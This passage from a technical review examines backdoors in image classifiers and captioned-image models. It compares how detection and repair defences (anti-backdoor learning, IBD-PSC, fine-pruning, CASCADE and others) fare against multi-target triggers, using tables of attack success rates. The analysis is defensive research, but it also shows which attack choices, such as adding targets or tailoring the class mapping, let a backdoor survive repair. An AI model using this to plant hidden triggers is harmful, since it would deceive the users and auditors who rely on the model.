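|---|---|---|---|
| K-Arm | Fewer than 20 per class | Useful for choosing the size limit | 3 to 6 minutes on TrojAI rounds 2 to 4 |
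| UMD | 10 to 20 per class | None | 18 minutes on CIFAR-10, 2.5 hours on GTSRB |
| MM-BD | None | None | 27 seconds on CIFAR-10, 8 minutes on Tiny-ImageNet |
| BTI-DBF | 5% of the training set's size | None | 77 seconds on CIFAR-10, 97 minutes on 200 ImageNet classes |
| BAN | 1% of the training set's size | None | 56 seconds on CIFAR-10, 19 minutes on 200 ImageNet classes |

UMD worked better with fewer clean images than its default number, as long as it had more than one per class. A trigger that has to work on many images of a class tends to pick up real features of the target class, and such features also transfer between clean pairs. UMD's developers suggest starting with about 15 images per class and halving the number if too many pairs show high transferability.

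### When more targets make detection easier

A detector that compares whole networks instead of classes could benefit from extra targets, because each one changes the network's behaviour further. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. In its scenario, a consumer protection authority pays a company to train a network and then checks whether the company added a backdoor.

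The triggers are semantic, meaning here whole pictures of an unrelated kind instead of patches. For example, a CIFAR-10 network might classify all pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses. The authority knows the training data and method, so it can train its own clean and backdoored networks for comparison.

To test a network, the authority shows it a set of probe images and compares its class scores with those of the clean reference networks. To make one type of probe, the authority searches for images that the suspect network confidently assigns to a class but represents internally in a different way from ordinary pictures of that class. In one backdoored network, the probes for "horse" looked like fruit. If the suspect network's scores on the probes differ too much from the clean networks' scores, the authority concludes that the network has a backdoor.

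Berta and colleagues measure detection with Youden's J, which is

J = share of backdoored networks detected + share of clean networks passed − 1.

J is 1 for a perfect detector and averages 0 for random guessing. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the generated probes gave J = 0.86 when one class had a backdoor and J = 1.00 when all ten did. Each test had 14 clean and 14 backdoored networks, so J = 0.86 means that 26 of the 28 were classified correctly, two fewer than at J = 1.00.

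The other probes gave similar results. The researchers tried five types of probe on networks with ordinary training and on networks trained to resist small image changes. J was higher with ten targets in seven of these ten comparisons and equal in the other three. The comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same networks.

SODA, which looks for an unusual class, did not benefit in the same way. On the networks trained to resist small changes, its J fell from 0.64 with one target to 0.21 with ten. On the ordinary networks it did little better than guessing, with a J of 0.07 for one target and 0.14 for ten.

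The comparison with reference networks takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as training one network, and someone who has downloaded a finished network without its training data can't use it. It may also work less well for patch backdoors. A semantic backdoor changes how the network classifies a broad range of unfamiliar pictures, and in these experiments the network often assigned unrelated images to the attacked class too. A patch backdoor can leave the network's outputs almost unchanged on every picture without the patch, so extra target classes would help detection only if the probes activated them.

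## Filtering poisoned images and repairing the network

A user who controls training can look for poisoned images and keep the network from learning them. Someone who has only the finished network can screen its inputs or change its weights until the trigger stops working. Most of these methods exploit some difference between an all-to-one backdoor and ordinary classification. That difference tends to shrink when the network must recognise the source class to output the target class.

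### Images that the network learns early

Anti-backdoor learning, a method from 2021, takes advantage of how easy an all-to-one patch is to learn. All the stamped images contain the same few pixels and have the same label, so the network fits them early in training, while it still confuses classes such as cats and dogs. The method sets aside the images whose loss falls fastest. In a second step, called unlearning, it trains the network to raise its loss on those images, which weakens the link between the patch and the target class.

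Under the next-class rule, the network can't fit the stamped images until it can tell the original classes apart, so they are no easier to learn than clean ones. In Wang and colleagues' all-to-X networks, the loss on poisoned images dropped quickly only when there was one target. With ten targets, it was higher than the loss on clean images, so a defender who sets aside the images with the lowest loss would collect mostly clean ones.

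### Predictions that stay the same

SCALE-UP (2023) multiplies the pixel values of a suspicious picture and checks whether the predicted class changes. A white square used as a trigger already has the highest possible values, so it stays white while the rest of the picture becomes too bright to recognise. In an all-to-one backdoor, the square alone is enough to keep the prediction the same, whereas the prediction for a clean picture usually changes.

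IBD-PSC (2024) amplifies the network's parameters rather than the picture. Many networks have batch normalisation layers, which bring neurons' outputs to a standard scale and then multiply them by learned factors. IBD-PSC enlarges these factors in several layers. Predictions for clean pictures soon change, but a network that has overfitted to a trigger keeps predicting the target class for pictures that contain it.

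Neither test suits an all-to-all backdoor, where the target class depends on the image's true class. A network that can no longer recognise an overexposed cat can't reliably label it a deer. When Nguyen and Tran blurred their test images, all-to-all attack success fell along with clean accuracy for the same reason. When Wang and colleagues amplified the normalisation layers, predictions for stamped images stayed stable only in networks with one target class.

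With one trigger per target, the patch alone determines the predicted class, so these tests should still work. Wang and colleagues checked this with One-to-N, where the strength of a single square selects the target. After they used IBD-PSC to choose training images for unlearning, One-to-N succeeded less than 40% of the time with two, five, eight or ten targets. The all-to-X backdoor succeeded 5.9% of the time with two targets, but 43.0%, 51.6% and 72.5% with five, eight and ten.

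The defence may have achieved less against One-to-N than this suggests. The attack still succeeded 34.4% of the time in one of the four cases, and the comparison omits the attack's success rate without a defence. In tests by Yin and colleagues, undefended One-to-N with ten targets succeeded as little as 42% of the time, so a success rate just below 40% might be only a small improvement.

Simpler measures can also work against a square trigger in a fixed place. Hou and colleagues altered the test images of a One-to-N attack with four targets. Shrinking each image and padding its border, which moves the square away from its usual corner, reduced the attack's success rate from 87.35% to 12.91%. Cropping and resizing made no difference. A user would have to check how much such an alteration lowers accuracy on clean images.

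### Neurons that only the backdoor uses

Fine-pruning (2018) disables neurons that stay inactive on clean images. Adversarial neuron pruning (Wu and Wang, 2021) disables the neurons where small, deliberately harmful changes have the greatest effect. Both methods work only if the backdoor depends on neurons that the network doesn't need for ordinary classification.

Pruning the neurons that clean pictures don't need should stop an all-to-all backdoor as well as an all-to-one backdoor, because both use such neurons to detect the patch. Wang and colleagues argue that pruning fails with several targets, because the network processes a stamped cat much as it does a clean one until it has recognised the cat. Their argument leaves out patch detection, so the need to recognise the source class is a weaker reason for pruning to fail than for the other two kinds of defence to fail.

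### Six defences against one white square

Wang and colleagues tested six defences on CIFAR-10 networks with their white-square trigger and a 5% poisoning rate. Four were the methods from 2018 to 2024 that neither reconstruct a trigger nor use adversarial pruning. The other two were Neural Cleanse, which looks for one class with an unusually small trigger, and V&B (2023). V&B also relies on the network learning poisoned images early, and uses a poisoned network to help train a clean one.

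The table gives the attack success rate after each defence, in per cent, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the largest standard deviation in each row, in percentage points.

| Defence | 1 target | 2 targets | 5 targets | 8 targets | 10 targets | Largest standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 87.4 | 86.7 | 1.5 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 2.0 | 86.0 | 78.4 | 81.2 | 79.0 | 5.3 |
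| V&B | 0.7 | 4.6 | 58.9 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 13.2 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.6 | 5.9 | 43.0 | 51.6 | 72.5 | 35.6 |
| SCALE-UP | 12.1 | 46.6 | 53.9 | 68.8 | 73.3 | 12.0 |
| Neural Cleanse | 6.0 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 9.2 |
| Fine-pruning | 1.3 | 79.3 | 71.5 | 47.1 | 5.8 | 40.4 |

All six defences worked well with one target. With more targets, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time in 14 of the 24 cases, and less than 20% of the time in only three.

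Some of these averages combine very different outcomes, so a user who repairs a single network can't count on getting the average result. After fine-pruning with eight targets, the attack success rate averaged 47.1% with a standard deviation of 40.4 points, roughly what would result if fine-pruning removed the backdoor in two runs and did almost nothing in the other three. IBD-PSC's results varied nearly as much, with standard deviations of 35.6 points for five targets and 34.0 for eight.

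The set-up may also have put some defences at a disadvantage. SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC normally screen images one at a time, but Wang and colleagues used them to select 1% of the training images for unlearning. Those 500 images could include at most a fifth of the 2,500 poisoned ones. Unlearning so few was enough when the backdoor had one target class, but may not be when it has several. Wang and colleagues also lowered the learning rate of the unlearning step in anti-backdoor learning because the original setting reduced accuracy on clean data, and this may have made the step less effective against the backdoor.

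### Results that don't fit the explanation

The same study contains a counterexample. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time after anti-backdoor learning, for every number of targets tested from two to ten. The table gives the remaining success, in per cent, for anti-backdoor learning and V&B at four poisoning rates, using the ordinary mappings from source to target classes.

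| Poisoning rate | Anti-backdoor learning: 2 targets | 5 targets | 10 targets | V&B: 2 targets | 5 targets | 10 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 49.3 | 41.4 | 13.6 |
| 0.4% | 34.8 | 8.2 | 10.3 | 62.7 | 80.8 | 75.3 |
| 0.6% | 68.5 | 51.2 | 44.1 | 70.0 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| 5% | 86.0 | 78.4 | 79.0 | 4.6 | 58.9 | 85.4 |

The attack is weaker at 0.2%, but without a defence it still succeeded 43.8% of the time with ten targets, so its weakness doesn't explain the result. The defence hadn't simply ruined the network either. With the defence, the attack succeeded 2.3% of the time with ten targets, well below the 10% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the network mostly gave stamped images their true labels.

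Slower learning of the poisoned images can't fully explain why anti-backdoor learning fails when there are extra targets. If it did, the defense should do worst with ten targets, but at poisoning rates of 0.4% and 0.6% the attack succeeded most often with two. V&B relies on the same assumption, yet with two targets it did far better at 5% than at the lower rates, the reverse of anti-backdoor learning. Anti-backdoor learning may interrupt training in a way that prevents a weak backdoor from forming, even if it picks the wrong images. Counting the stamped images among those it sets aside would test this.

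Fine-pruning also had an unexpected effect at the 5% poisoning rate. The attack succeeded less often after fine-pruning as the number of targets rose from two to ten, even though a backdoor with ten targets depends most on recognising the picture. With ten targets, the average success rate was 5.8%, again below the 10% expected from random answers, so in most runs fine-pruning probably removed the backdoor without destroying the network's ability to recognise pictures. This fits the idea that the patch has its own detector neurons, which pruning can disable. But the result didn't hold at lower poisoning rates, where fine-pruning left success rates between 23.1% and 44.6% with ten targets.

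These figures are for arbitrary mappings. When Wang and colleagues chose the mapping to suit the network, the attack survived better in 58 of 72 comparisons at poisoning rates from 0.2% to 0.6%. With ten targets, the average advantage was 13.5 points.

### Repairing a network with ten triggers

Li and colleagues used 500 clean images to try to repair CIFAR-10 networks that each contained ten triggers. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on those images, and neural attention distillation adds a second network, the teacher, to guide this training. The anti-backdoor model uses interactions between triggers, and Li and colleagues describe it as non-invasive.

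The table shows the percentage of attacks that still succeed, averaged over the ten triggers, with separate columns for the checkerboard patch. Clean accuracy is for the network whose triggers share a target class.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | Shared target: average | Shared target: checkerboard | Next-class rule: average | Next-class rule: checkerboard | Random targets: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
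| None | 93.98 | 98.21 | 100.00 | 82.45 | 81.00 | 88.33 |
| Fine-tuning | 91.40 | 79.85 | 28.12 | 70.31 | 75.33 | 86.28 |
| Fine-pruning | 83.00 | 65.09 | 22.91 | 64.26 | 52.38 | 80.07 |
| Neural attention distillation | 85.50 | 30.79 | 12.91 | 53.54 | 20.38 | 62.88 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 85.30 | 9.74 | 1.10 | 67.54 | 74.18 | 79.12 |
| Anti-backdoor model | 89.51 | 23.67 | 15.21 | 49.30 | 46.52 | 68.05 |

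Adversarial neuron pruning worked best with a shared target, though it lowered clean accuracy by 8.7 points. It nearly eliminated the checkerboard trigger's effect there but barely weakened it under the next-class rule. Some of the 15-point drop in average attack success under that rule may have come from general damage to the network. Clean accuracy fell from 93.44% to 86.60%, and a network that recognises fewer images also sends fewer to the intended target. If attack success had fallen in proportion to clean accuracy, that would account for about six of the 15 points.

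The results for random targets are harder to explain. If each trigger had its own fixed target, as seems likely, the network didn't need to recognise the source class, yet the attack's success rate after adversarial neuron pruning was even higher than under the next-class rule. Having several targets must therefore make repair harder for some other reason. When the ten triggers share a target, they may rely on some of the same neurons to raise that class's score, so disabling a few weakens them all. A repair may have to disable a separate group of neurons for each target if the targets differ.

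Some of the random-target data look unreliable. The results for fine-pruning and neural attention distillation are identical to two decimal places for four of the ten triggers, and differ only in the first digit for three more. This is probably a copying error, so the average for at least one of these two defenses deserves little weight. The results for adversarial neuron pruning don't show this pattern.

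Hou and colleagues also found that adversarial neuron pruning struggled with several targets. After pruning, their attack on CIFAR-10, which used hidden pictures of five target classes as triggers, still succeeded 88.93% of the time with one trigger per target and 90.93% with ten. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point, so they may have pruned too few neurons. Their triggers also contain features of the target class, which the network needs to classify clean pictures, so there may be few neurons that serve only the backdoor and can be removed.

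In the same experiments, neural attention distillation reduced the attack success rate to about 10%, but clean accuracy fell to 40.78% or less. Li and colleagues kept clean accuracy above 85% with the same method, so the settings that Hou and colleagues used may partly explain the drop.

Combining methods may work better. In preliminary tests, Li and colleagues used unlearning to expose the backdoor and then applied a second defence, such as fine-tuning or adversarial neuron pruning. Attack success fell to 3% or less, and clean accuracy stayed above 90%. They don't state whether the attacks used a shared target or the next-class rule. The improvement over pruning alone would be moderate with a shared target, where pruning left attack success at 9.74%, but very large under the next-class rule.

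### Checking whether the label fits the picture

Another way to filter training data is to look for wrong labels. This doesn't depend on how easily the network learns the backdoor or how many target classes the backdoor has. A cat image stamped with a trigger and labelled "deer" is mislabelled whatever rule the attacker used to choose the label.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, developed a method of this kind in August 2026 for models that learn from pictures with captions. An attacker poisons such data by adding a trigger to a picture and replacing its caption with one about the target. The method, CASCADE, uses pre-trained models to convert the picture and its caption into lists of numbers whose similarity it can measure. It also generates a representation of the caption that the picture itself suggests, and computes

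gap = |similarity of picture and suggested caption − similarity of picture and actual caption|.

A large gap indicates that the actual caption doesn't fit. CASCADE accepts pairs with clearly small gaps as clean and takes the 100 pairs with the largest gaps as examples of poison. It then compares the captions of the uncertain pairs with those 100. For each caption, it computes a score α, equal to 1 minus the average similarity to the examples, and then

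p = (1 + number of examples with a score of at least α) / 101.

Each example's score measures how much it differs from the other 99. A small p means that the caption is unlike the poisoned ones, and CASCADE accepts the pair as clean if p is at most a chosen limit ε. If the poisoned captions among the uncertain ones come from the same distribution as the examples, the chance of accepting a poisoned one at this stage is at most ε.

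Chen and colleagues tested nine attacks on the CC3M collection of captioned pictures, with a poisoning rate of 0.5%. When they set the threshold to catch every poisoned pair, CASCADE also flagged an average of 5.79% of the clean pairs. In a collection of three million pairs, a user would discard about 170,000 clean ones to remove 15,000 poisoned ones. Models trained on the filtered data correctly classified 58.17% of ImageNet pictures on average, slightly below the 59.69% for models trained on clean data. The attack success rate fell from 80.37% to 0.12% on average, and from 100% to zero for the patch from *BadNets*.

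These attacks had a single target, usually "banana", but Chen and colleagues report that CASCADE also works with several. The first stage should be unaffected, because it checks each picture against its own caption. The second stage may become less precise. With five equally common targets, only about a fifth of the examples would share a poisoned caption's target, so the caption's average similarity to the examples would be lower. The limit on missed poison could still hold, but CASCADE might have to flag more clean pairs.

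For an ordinary classifier, a user could make a similar check by comparing the training labels with a trusted network's predictions. This should flag many of the mislabelled images in an all-to-all attack, along with clean images that the trusted network misclassifies. It would miss attacks such as FFCBA, which add triggers only to correctly labelled images.
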